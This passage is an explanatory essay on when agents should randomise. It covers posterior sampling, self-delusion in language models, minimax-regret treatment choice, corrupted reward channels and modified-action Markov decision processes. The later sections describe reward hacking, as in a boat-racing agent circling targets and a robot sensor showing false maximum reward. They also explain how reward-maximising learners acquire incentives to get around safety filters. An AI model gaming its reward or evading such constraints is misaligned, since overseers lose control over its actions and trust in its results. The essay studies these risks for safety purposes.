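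The difference can be much larger. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes a case that can be pictured as a row of 101 levers. The first always pays 0.99. One of the other 100 always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always pulls the first lever has a regret of 1. An agent that uses posterior sampling never pulls the first lever, because it isn't the best one under any hypothesis. It tries the others until it finds the one that pays, which takes about 50 pulls on average.

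People usually choose posterior sampling anyway because Bayes-optimal policies are hard to compute. A direct search has to consider every sequence of actions and results, and with two treatments, two results and 20 patients there are about a trillion. The calculation is simpler when the levers are independent and the agent *discounts* later rewards, which means it counts them for less. In 1979 the statistician John Gittins showed how to calculate an index for each lever separately, such that always pulling the lever with the highest index is optimal. In simulations on *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule*, a web page by Ortega, posterior sampling came close to this optimum.

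Posterior sampling can even do better than Gittins's rule in the long run, if performance is measured by undiscounted regret. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, point out that an agent following Gittins's rule may permanently abandon the best lever after a finite number of pulls. This makes sense if the agent cares little about the distant future, but its undiscounted regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

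### What a random draw takes into account

Qu and colleagues also try to explain why posterior sampling balances exploring and earning so well, since no step of the procedure weighs one against the other. They consider an agent that wants to minimise the sum, over all future rounds, of the square of its expected regret in each round. With two actions, the best policy for this agent chooses its expected next reward x to minimise

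(M − x)² + νx.

M is the reward the agent would expect if it could find out which action was better before choosing. The first term favours the action that looks better now, and the second favours the one that looks worse. The second term's weight, ν, reflects how much uncertainty remains about which action is better.

Posterior sampling minimises an expression of the same form, in which ν is the covariance between the actions' difference in reward and the sign of that difference. Suppose the wires on the panel with the $10 and $2 gates are crossed with probability 0.3. Then M is 10 and the covariance is 6.72, so the expression is smallest at x = 10 − 3.36 = 6.64. The left lever is worth 7.6 and the right lever 4.4. Posterior sampling pulls the left lever 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 × 7.6 + 0.3 × 4.4 = 6.64.

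This doesn't conflict with the argument against coin flips, because squaring the expected regret makes the objective non-linear in the policy. Qu and colleagues chose the square because keeping the sum finite guarantees that ordinary regret grows no faster than √T. The squared objective is a convenient substitute for minimising ordinary regret directly, and a deterministic policy would still do at least as well at minimising ordinary regret.

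The comparison also shows a weakness of posterior sampling. Suppose one action has a known reward and the other looks very slightly worse but is highly uncertain. Over a long series of rounds, the agent should try the uncertain action, since it would learn nothing from the known one. Posterior sampling tries the uncertain one only about half the time. The covariance measures how unsure the agent is, not how much it could learn from each action. If the gates are silent and the agent never sees its money, ν is still 6.72. Posterior sampling then gives up 96 cents a pull (7.60 − 6.64) to explore a panel it can learn nothing about.

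### Learning in almost any environment

Leike and colleagues proved that posterior sampling eventually does well in far more complicated settings than a row of levers. Each hypothesis is a whole environment, where what happens next can depend on everything that has happened before. The agent draws one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for it long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted reward still to come, and then draws again.

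An agent sometimes has to keep each draw for several steps. Ortega and Braun describe two possible environments, one that gives a reward only after k consecutive uses of action A and another that requires k consecutive uses of action B. An agent that draws again at every step keeps switching between A and B, so it needs roughly 2ᵏ steps to get k in a row by chance, or about a thousand steps when k = 10. An agent that keeps each draw for k steps soon finds the reward.

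The main theorem concerns the gap between the expected discounted reward of the best policy and that of posterior sampling, both measured from the agent's current situation onwards. The average gap shrinks to zero as time passes, a property that Leike and colleagues call *asymptotic optimality in mean*. The theorem requires that:

- the agent's hypotheses form a list, possibly infinite, that includes the true environment with a positive prior probability;
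- there are finitely many possible actions and observations;
- rewards are bounded, and discounting gives them a finite total.

The set of all computable environments satisfies the first condition. AIXI instead plans for all of them at once and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, reports Laurent Orseau's proof that a Bayes-optimal agent like this is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, because it may stop exploring too soon. Suppose AIXI's prior gives high probability to the hypothesis that pressing a button will end all rewards, when pressing it would in fact double them. If AIXI gets a decent reward without pressing the button, it may never press it and never find out that the hypothesis is wrong. An agent that samples will eventually draw a hypothesis on which pressing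 the button is best.

That willingness to experiment is dangerous if the button really ends all rewards. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case there is treasure inside. Once the agent is trapped, every action is equally bad, so it counts as acting optimally by their definition. AIXI's caution could easily be worth more than a guarantee of asymptotic optimality.

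Leike and colleagues need mild conditions on discounting and a further assumption, *recoverability*, to show that total regret grows more slowly than time. Recoverability means that an agent that has behaved badly can switch to the best policy and get nearly all of the value it would have had if it had behaved well, with the remaining loss shrinking over time. Even then, the theorem doesn't establish how long the agent will take to learn.

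In all of these results, the agent observes its reward at each step. It may never identify its environment exactly, but its posterior settles on environments that it can't tell apart from the true one under the policy it is following, and these must give it the same rewards. If the agent couldn't see its rewards, two environments could look identical but have opposite best actions, as with the silent gates.

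### Sampling from predictions of oneself

Ortega and Braun derive posterior sampling by giving the central role to an agent's probabilities for its own choices, which Levi and Spohn thought were useless in deliberation. Their paper *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008, published in a journal in 2010) starts with a designer who knows a good policy for each possible environment but not which environment the agent will face. The agent should behave as much as possible like the policy made for the environment it is in. It doesn't know which policy that is, so it predicts what the right policy would do and draws its action from that prediction.

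"As much as possible" has a precise meaning here. Ortega and Braun minimise *relative entropy*, the average number of extra bits it takes to record the right policy's behaviour in a code designed for the agent's own behaviour. In the doctor's case, the right policy gives A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, as far as she knows. If she gives A with probability q, the average cost is

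−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q).

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.88 bits. For a fair coin it is 1 bit. If she always gives A, it is infinite, because the right policy might be to give B, which she would never do.

Sampling is therefore the best policy by this standard, but the standard penalises the doctor for ruling out what might be the right treatment, not for giving the wrong one. Ortega states on his web page that the method does not maximise expected utility. Ortega and Braun (2013) defend it as a principled response to *policy uncertainty*, which arises when an agent lacks the time or computing power to find its best policy. This is a good reason to accept an imperfect method in a long problem with feedback. It is a weak reason for the doctor to sample when treating her last patient, since she can see without difficult calculation that 0.7 is more than 0.3.

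### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

In their derivation, Ortega and Braun first treated actions and observations alike, updating on both by Bayes's rule. This was a mistake, because the agent can't learn anything new about the world from an action it has drawn from its own beliefs. They compare this to a statistician who uses her model to simulate a data point. She wouldn't add the simulated point to her data as if she had observed it, but if she feeds it into an outside process, she can learn from the result.

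The agent must therefore treat its past actions as *interventions*, values that it has set itself, and its observations as ordinary evidence. The probability of hypothesis m is then proportional to

P(m) × ∏ₜ P(oₜ | m, earlier events, aₜ),

where aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is the observation that follows it. The formula has no factor for how likely the agent would have been to take those actions if m were true. Ortega and Braun call the resulting method the *Bayesian control rule*. For an agent with a faulty execution channel, the intended action is the one to treat as an intervention. If the agent sees which gate opened, that is an observation, and can tell it about the wiring.

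*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows what goes wrong without this distinction. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who is told where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the model watches the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there. When the model has to choose without being told, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and makes the same inference from its own choice. It becomes certain of finding the prize, although the chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

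Seeing the results may not be enough to cure it. In their second example, the best of five levers pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model, which starts with a probability of 0.2 for each lever, pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. This should lower its probability for lever 3 to 0.25/(0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 0.08. But if it also counts its own pull as evidence, the calculation becomes

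(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3.

The failure has made the model more confident in lever 3, and so more likely to pull it again. With this mistaken update, the model ended up mostly on a wrong lever in two of three sample runs of twenty rounds, whereas it found the best lever in all three runs with the correct update.

Ortega and colleagues think that language models can make the same error. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and each word it produces becomes part of the input for later predictions. It learned to predict from text by people who often knew things that the text doesn't state. If it guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may then treat its own sentence as evidence from someone who had seen the menu. Training new models on such output could reinforce the error. The effect is small when the user's words already settle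 the question.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to have the model take its own actions during training and have the expert reveal, after each one, what it would have done in the same situation. The model's action takes effect, but the model is scored on the probability it gave to the expert's action. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes. Recordings of past experts are not enough in general, because they don't show what an expert would have done after an action the expert never took. They left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

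Ortega and Braun show that the two ways of updating agree for a deterministic agent, whose actions follow with certainty from a single policy and what has happened so far. The actions then have a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, so counting them as evidence changes nothing.

An action is not evidence in itself, but it can make later observations more informative. In another of Ortega and Braun's examples, a device has a green light and a red light, and you want to know which controls the other. The controlling light is on half the time, and the other matches it three times in four. You learn nothing from just seeing both lights on, because this is equally probable either way. But if you switch the green light on yourself and see that the red one is on too, the probability that green is in control rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because the red light would be on with probability 3/4 if green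 controls red and 1/2 if red controls green.

### A share of control for each hypothesis

Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on embedded agency, defends posterior sampling as a fair way to divide control among hypotheses. The hypotheses are like voters, each with a favourite action and a weight equal to its probability. If the agent maximises expected reward, an improbable hypothesis can determine the action if it predicts an enormous reward. The agent could prevent this by taking the action with the most total weight, but hypotheses that favour other actions would then have no influence. Posterior sampling gives each hypothesis control for a share of the time equal to its probability.

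Garrabrant shows that this follows from using a different kind of average. For each hypothesis, take the probability that the agent will do what is best according to that hypothesis. The ordinary weighted average of these probabilities is highest when the agent always takes the favourite. The weighted *geometric* average, which multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight, is highest when the agent samples. For the doctor, who has a weight of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, the two averages are:

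| Probability of giving A | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 |

The geometric average falls to zero if any hypothesis's recommended action has no chance of being taken. Maximising this average is equivalent to minimising the number of bits in Ortega and Braun's derivation, because both depend on the average logarithm of the same probabilities.

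Garrabrant's practical argument for posterior sampling is that it can correct errors that other methods may never discover. Suppose one hypothesis is almost exactly right, but wrongly predicts that wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. If that hypothesis has enough weight, an agent that follows the majority or maximises expected reward will never take the action, and so will never discover the error. Random exploration may not help if it becomes less frequent over time. For example, if the agent explores on day t with probability 1/t, and the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, there is about a 29% chance that the agent will never explore on those days. Posterior sampling does better because, on those days, the agent still has some chance of acting on a hypothesis that predicts no wolves. If that hypothesis is right, it gains weight each time the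 agent acts on it.

Garrabrant assumes that the agent gets good feedback about what it is trying to achieve. Without feedback this argument fails, because nothing raises the share of a minority hypothesis that is right or lowers the share of one that is wrong. Sampling would still limit the influence of hypotheses that predict extravagant payoffs, but so does following the majority, and the doctor who follows the majority is right 70% of the time, compared with 58% if she samples. Giving each voter a chance could still be fair if the voters were people with competing claims, even if nobody learned anything from the result. But hypotheses about drugs or wiring have no interests of their own, so it is hard to see why the doctor should choose the wrong treatment more often in order to be fair to them.

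The division of control also depends on what counts as one hypothesis. Leike and colleagues note that the agent's overall mixture of environments can sometimes be one of its hypotheses. If the mixture has a prior probability close to 1, posterior sampling will behave like the Bayes-optimal policy most of the time.

In the lever panel example, suppose the wires are crossed with probability 0.3 and a third lever always pays $9. If "crossed" and "straight" are separate hypotheses, the best lever under each pays $10, so posterior sampling never pulls the third. If a single hypothesis instead includes a 30% chance of crossed wires, the third lever is best, since the other two are worth only $7.60 and $4.40 on average. With separate hypotheses and visible payments, an agent that samples expects $6.64 on its first pull, which reveals the wiring, and gets $10 on every pull after that. By the fourth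 pull it is ahead, on average, of an agent that always takes the $9. If the sampling agent never sees what it has won, it falls a further $2.36 behind, on average, with each pull.

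## Reasons to randomise when nothing will be learned (2000s to today)

An agent that samples from its posterior without feedback gives up expected reward to explore but learns nothing. It may still have another reason to randomise, which is to limit how much it can lose if it is wrong.

The theory of *partial monitoring* covers learners that see only a signal related to their loss. The learner knows the loss and signal each action would produce in each situation, but it doesn't know which situation it is in. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter with three answers. If it answers "spam" or "not spam", it loses 1 when it is wrong, but it never finds out whether it was. If it answers "don't know", it loses a fixed amount c and learns what the message was.

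Regret here is the filter's total loss minus that of the best single answer in hindsight. For the worst sequence of T messages, even the best learner's regret grows in one of four ways:

| Class | Growth of regret | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | None | "Don't know" is free |
| Easy | √T | "Don't know" costs at most 1/2 |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | "Don't know" costs more than 1/2 |
| Hopeless | T | There is no "don't know" |

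Over a million messages, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) named the four classes and showed that almost all problems with two outcomes fall into one of them. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for any finite number of actions and outcomes.

Whether a problem is easy or hard depends on how much loss the filter incurs to gather information. If the penalty for "don't know" is below 1/2, it is the best answer whenever spam and genuine mail are about equally common. The filter then only has to compare it with one of the two guesses, and when they are close, gathering more evidence adds almost no loss. If the penalty is above 1/2, one of the guesses is always better, so the filter incurs a substantial loss each time it answers "don't know" to gather evidence. After m such answers, its estimate of the share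 of spam is off by about 1/√m, and acting on that error for T messages can add a loss of about T/√m. The total loss, roughly m + T/√m, is smallest when m is about T^(2/3).

Without the third answer, the filter receives the same blank signal whether every message is spam or none is. Each answer is wrong in one of these two cases, so over T messages its losses in the two cases add up to T, and it loses at least T/2 in one of them. A filter set up for the right case would lose nothing. Exploring can't help, because the signal is the same after either answer, but randomising can. A filter that always answers "spam" may lose T, while one that tosses a fair coin for each message has an expected loss of T/2 whatever the messages are.

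Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, calls the same problem "matching pennies in the dark". He considers comparing the learner with someone who knows the answer too strict, and instead uses a standard that Aldo Rustichini proposed in 1999. This standard judges a policy by its loss in the worst situation consistent with the signals, and compares it with the best policy on that measure. In the dark game, the best policy is to flip a fair coin. No problem is hopeless by this standard, since regret need never grow faster than T^(2/3). When signals are more informative, exploring can still be worthwhile because it narrows down the possible situations. Once the learner has learned all it can from the signals, it has to choose among actions whose ranking depends on something it will never observe.

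### Capping the loss

Suppose option A pays $4 in a good state of the world and loses $1 in a bad one, while option B pays nothing in either. The agent has no probabilities for the two states and will get no evidence about them. If it chooses A with probability p, its expected regret is 4(1 − p) in the good state and p in the bad one.

| Probability of A | Regret in the good state | Regret in the bad state | Larger of the two |
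|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two regrets are equal at p = 0.8, and any other probability makes one of them larger. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The linearity argument against coin flips doesn't apply to this rule because, although the regret in each state is linear in p, the larger of the two regrets is not.

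A different rule for an agent without a prior is *maximin*, which picks the policy with the best worst outcome. Here it picks B, because any policy that might choose A might lose $1. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, show that when the alternative is to keep the status quo, a maximin agent quite generally does so regardless of its data. This seems too cautious, and it is a large part of the case for looking at regret instead.

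A Bayesian will object that no agent with a prior needs the coin. If the good state has probability π, then A has an expected value of 4π − (1 − π), or 5π − 1, so the agent should choose A if π is above 0.2 and B if it is below. The coin's expected regret is 0.8 whatever π is, and the expected regret of the better fixed option is never higher. For example, if the agent thinks the states are equally likely, always choosing A has an expected regret of 0.5.

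The objection succeeds against anyone who can say whether the probability is above or below 0.2, which takes much less than a precise prior. But suppose an agent can say only that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.4. If it judges each policy by its highest expected regret over that range, it should again choose A with probability 0.8. The same is true of any range that extends to both sides of 0.2, while an agent whose whole range lies above 0.2 should simply choose A. Icard notes that protection against misguided priors was one of the main arguments for randomised experiments in an influential 1978 paper by Donald Rubin.

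### Aiming through a faulty channel

If an execution channel swaps the two options with probability 0.1, an agent that commands A with probability q executes A with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. To execute A with probability 0.8, it must command A with probability 0.875. More generally, if the swap probability is e, it must command A with probability (0.8 − e)/(1 − 2e), as long as that is between 0 and 1.

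| Swap probability | Probability of commanding A | Probability of executing A | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | Any | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the swap probability is 0.2, the agent does not need to randomise, because the fault adds exactly as much randomness as the agent wants. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the fault adds too much, so the agent can only command A and accept higher regret.

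These figures measure regret relative to the better option taking effect every time. If the agent instead compares itself with the best command it could have given, a swap probability of 0.1 shrinks both differences by a fifth, from 4 and 1 to 3.2 and 0.8. Their ratio doesn't change, so the agent should command A with probability 0.8, even though A then takes effect with probability 0.74. An agent that cares about the money it misses, whatever the cause, should command A with probability 0.875.

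If the swap probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the minimax regret rule selects the fair coin in the earlier example of two actions worth 10 and 6. Either fixed command could leave the agent 4 short of what the other would have achieved, while the coin leaves it at most 2 short on average.

### Dividing patients between treatments

Economists have developed the minimax-regret argument mainly for planners who choose medical treatments or public policies. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) summarises work he began around 1990 on *partial identification*. A quantity is partially identified if even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it down to a range. A planner faces a decision under *ambiguity* if the best choice depends on where in that range the true value lies and the planner has no credible probabilities for the values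 in it.

Suppose half of all patients with a disease now get a new treatment, and 80% of them survive. Their doctors chose who would get it, so the other half might have responded quite differently. If none of the others would have survived on it, the survival rate with everyone treated would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. If all of them would have, it would be 90%. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow this range. If everyone used to get an old treatment and half survived, the new one could be anywhere from 10 percentage points worse to 40 better.

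With L and U for the lower and upper limits on each treatment's survival rate, Manski's formula for the share of patients who should get treatment B is

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

If B is the old treatment, its share is 10/(10 + 40), so 20% of patients should get the old treatment and 80% the new one. The population then loses at most 8 percentage points of survival compared with the better treatment, whereas giving everyone the new treatment risks a loss of 10 points and giving everyone the old one risks a loss of 40. Manski compares splitting patients this way to not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

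Dividing a population gives more security than tossing one coin for everybody. With a large population, the loss of 8 points is close to what will happen in the worst case. With a single toss it is only an average, and there is a one-in-five chance that everyone gets the old treatment when the new one might have been 40 points better. The two plans have the same expected regret, so the minimax-regret rule doesn't distinguish between them, but a planner might well. A drawback of dividing the population is that patients with the same disease get different treatment. An agent that makes the same choice many times is in a similar position. Over 1,000 rounds in an unchanging state, choosing A with probability 0.8 independently in each round keeps the total regret near $800, while always choosing A risks $1,000.

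### When the data are noisy as well

Most real studies have sampling error in addition to a range that more data can't narrow. In *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, Qiu and Stoye (2026) use a simple model in which a study estimates a treatment's effect with standard error σ, and the effect in the population of interest may differ from the effect in the study by up to k. If k is at most σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, the minimax-regret rule is to treat everyone if the estimate is positive and nobody if it is negative, as if k were zero. If k is larger, a planner following minimax regret has to randomise for some estimates.

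One optimal rule is to treat with probability (x + k*)/(2k*) when the estimate x lies between −k* and k*, and to do what the sign of x suggests otherwise. The cutoff k* is the positive solution of

k*/(2k) − 1/2 + Φ(−k*/σ) = 0,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For k = 2 and σ = 1, k* is about 1.88, so an estimate of 1 calls for treating with probability 0.77. If σ were 2 instead, the same estimate would call for treating everyone.

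A worse study removes the need to randomise deliberately because minimax regret judges the rule before the study takes place, when the noise in the estimate already makes the decision partly random. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, credit Manski with the observation that sampling error can serve as a randomising device for a planner who isn't allowed to use one openly. A swap probability of 0.2 played the same role for the agent with the faulty channel.

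Qiu and Stoye use their model to ask whether a Colombian programme that subsidises college for poor students with high test scores should raise the required score. The data show the subsidy's effect only for students close to the existing cutoffs, so the answer depends on how much the effect could differ for students further away. For an increase of 38 points, they estimate a loss of about $6,400 per affected student, with a standard error of about $1,100. If the error from extrapolating is at most about $4,100, the rule is not to raise the score. If it could be as large as about $12,200, the rule is to raise the score with probability 0.24. In most of the cases they consider, the rule doesn't randomise. They chose the limits on the error somewhat arbitrarily and describe parts of the exercise as leaps of faith.

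Minimax regret also does not always single out one rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when k is large enough compared with σ, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest possible maximum regret, and these can recommend quite different actions for the same data. They suggest using the one that randomises least often, since governments may be reluctant to give a policy to only part of the population. In some other problems the criterion gives no guidance. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) finds that if the planner cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of their average, then for common study designs every rule is optimal, including rules that ignore the data. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) derives approximately optimal rules for large samples.

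### Why obey the coin?

Suppose the agent choosing between A and B tosses its weighted coin, and the coin lands on B. The agent has learned nothing about the state of the world. Doing B risks a regret of 4, and ignoring the coin and doing A risks a regret of 1, but tossing again has an expected regret of at most 0.8. By the same rule that led it to toss the coin, the agent should toss again. The same happens if the coin lands on A, because 0.8 is still less than 1, so an agent that applied the rule again after every toss would never act.

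The difficulty is that the case for randomising depends on when the policy is evaluated. Minimax regret treats the choice as a game against an opponent, usually called Nature, who picks the worst state for the agent. The coin helps only if Nature has to pick before the coin lands. If Nature could wait, it would pick the bad state after A and the good state after B, and the agent's regret would be 1 or 4.

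Aradillas Fernández and colleagues find a related instability in planners who consider several priors at once. Such a planner can choose a rule before seeing the data or choose an action afterwards, and the two methods often disagree, though they always agree when there is only one prior. Randomising can be the only optimal choice even for a planner who already has the data, but this planner still makes the calculation before knowing the random outcome.

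A Bayesian who gives the good state a probability of exactly 0.2 is indifferent between A and B, and so has no reason to obey or disobey the coin. For any other agent, the minimax-regret argument supports adopting a randomised policy only if the agent will stick to it. An agent could ensure this by letting a machine toss the coin and act on the result. A channel with a swap probability of 0.2 has the same effect, since the agent commands A and has no chance to reconsider. A planner who divides a large population has less to reconsider, because the overall result is nearly certain in advance. Even so, a doctor whose patient draws the old treatment could ask why this patient shouldn't have the new one.

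### Rewards that may be false

An agent may see a reward after every action and still not learn how well it is doing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one example, a program trained on a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. In another, which is imagined, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

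No agent can do well without some limit on the sensor errors. Every possible world has a mirror image in which each true reward r is 1 − r, but sensor errors make the agent observe the same rewards. Whatever the agent does, its true rewards in the two worlds average 1/2 per step. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

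They then make the problem easier by assuming that at most q states have false rewards, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common: at least half have a true reward of 1/2 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. An agent that maximises observed reward can still end up permanently in a state with a false reward, and so can a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. Once the Bayesian agent has seen every state, it settles on the one that looks best given its prior, but in some world consistent with everything it has seen, that state has almost no true reward. With 100 states that might have false rewards, either agent's regret can reach 0.99 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1.

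A *quantilising* agent, an idea from Jessica Taylor, visits every state, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose one state in 100 is false and δ is 0.9. At least ten states should qualify, and at most one of them is false, so the agent has at least a 90% chance of a true reward of 0.9 or more. Its expected reward is then at least 0.81 and its regret at most 0.19. For q false states among N, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/N), and the regret per step is at most

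1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

If one state in a thousand is false, this is about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid of tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, between one and four "goal" tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The average true rewards per step were:

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
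|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action from experience, and its softmax version takes actions that look better more often. Both include random moves, but these hardly helped, because the agents kept returning to the false tile. The quantilising agent instead randomises over where to settle. With four goal tiles and one false one, an even choice among the five would earn 0.72 on average, which is close to the results. With one goal tile, an even choice between it and the false tile would earn 0.45. All three versions earned less than that, and the strictest earned much less. The regret bound doesn't cover these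 grids, because most of their tiles are poor. The results also varied greatly between runs, as expected when an agent settles on either a goal tile or the false one.

The Bayesian objection applies here too. The Bayesian agent does badly in the worst world its hypotheses allow, but it still has the highest expected reward under its own prior. Everitt and colleagues accept that randomising would achieve nothing if the false states were scattered at random. They compare it to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, which is fast on most lists but slow on a few. They argue that false rewards are like those few lists, because in their examples the agent prefers exactly the states with false rewards. That is a good reason to distrust the highest observed reward, but an agent that can put this distrust into its prior may not need to randomise. On the grid, it could decide that a reward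 of 1 is probably false and go straight to a tile that shows 0.9. Quantilising is more useful to a designer who expects some rewards to be false but can't say what the false ones will look like.

Better evidence is even more useful. An agent that can learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really so valuable, can check one report against another. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it observes each one either from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2q different states. The second condition works because the correct reports always outnumber the false ones.

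They left open how to make quantilising practical. Their version for problems in which the agent can't stay in one place starts by estimating the value of every fixed policy, which is feasible only in very small environments. Everitt later worked with Langlois on interference with an agent's actions rather than its rewards.

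## Learning agents whose actions are changed before they take effect (2016 to today)

An agent may learn by trial and error while something keeps changing its actions. For example, a safety filter may block certain moves, or a robot may damage its arm and lose control of it. Langlois and Everitt found that common learning methods can arrive at different policies under such interference, even though the methods are designed to find the same policies without it.

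Their model extends the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in *reinforcement learning*, which studies agents that learn from rewards. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The state and action determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. In a *modified-action Markov decision process*, the probability that the agent executes a in state s is

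P(a | π, s).

In the ordinary problem, P is the probability π gives to a. With a fixed execution channel, it is the average of G(a | intended action) over the actions π might pick. But P can also depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states.

Suppose a filter forbids one of three actions and scales up the probabilities of the other two so that they sum to 1. If the policy gives the permitted actions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the agent executes them with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. No fixed channel could do this for every policy, because what replaces the forbidden action depends on the probabilities the policy gave the other two.

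### Three objectives that come apart

The simplest objective is *reward maximisation*. The learner tries different policies, adds up the rewards from each and keeps the one that scores best. Evolution strategies work this way, by making small random variations to a policy and moving towards those that score higher. The score reflects any changes made to the actions, so the policy with the highest expected score is the best one given the interference.

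*Q-learning* instead keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of how much the agent will earn if it executes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. When the agent executes a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Langlois and Everitt assume that the agent can see which action it executed, and that it updates the entry for that action, not for the one it intended. The maximum also takes for granted that the agent will be able to execute the best action in s′. P therefore appears nowhere in the equation that the values have to satisfy. Langlois and Everitt prove that the values converge to those of the ordinary problem, as long as the agent goes on executing every action in every state. Picking an intended action at random now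 and then may not ensure this, since the channel could block some actions altogether.

*Sarsa* replaces the maximum with the value of one next action. In an ordinary problem, this is the action the policy picks in s′. When something interferes, it could be the action the policy picks, which gives Virtual Sarsa, or the action the agent executes, which gives Empirical Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, learns what follows from executing a, including any later interference. But the agent then picks the action with the highest value in the current state, as if it were certain to execute that action.

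A choice between two lever panels shows how all three objectives differ. The old panel has the $10 and $2 gates, and on each pull there is some probability that its levers are swapped. The new panel always pays $8. The agent picks a panel, which it can do reliably, and then pulls a lever.

| Swap probability | Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Empirical Sarsa | Reward maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Old panel, $9.20 | Old panel, $9.20 | Old panel, $9.20 |
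| 0.3 | Old panel, $7.60 | New panel, $8 | New panel, $8 |
| 0.9 | Old panel, $2.80 | New panel, $8 | Old panel, other lever, $9.20 |

When the swap probability is 0.9, the agent trained by Q-learning correctly learns that opening the left gate is worth $10, but it goes to the old panel and pulls the left lever, which opens the right gate nine times out of ten. An agent trained by Empirical Sarsa would pull the same lever there, but it learns that going to the old panel earns only $2.80 on average, so it goes to the new one. The reward maximiser goes to the old panel and pulls the right lever.

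Langlois and Everitt say a method has an *adversarial state incentive* if it favours policies that steer towards states with less interference, as in choosing the new panel. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it favours policies that get around the interference where it occurs, as in pulling the other lever. Reward maximisation has both incentives, Empirical Sarsa has only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither. Langlois and Everitt call the incentives adversarial because an agent could use the same tactics to defeat a safety constraint. A designer who wants a robot to learn its task without learning to get around a filter might therefore prefer Q-learning, although it would also fail to teach the robot to protect its arm.

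### A drink that makes later moves unreliable

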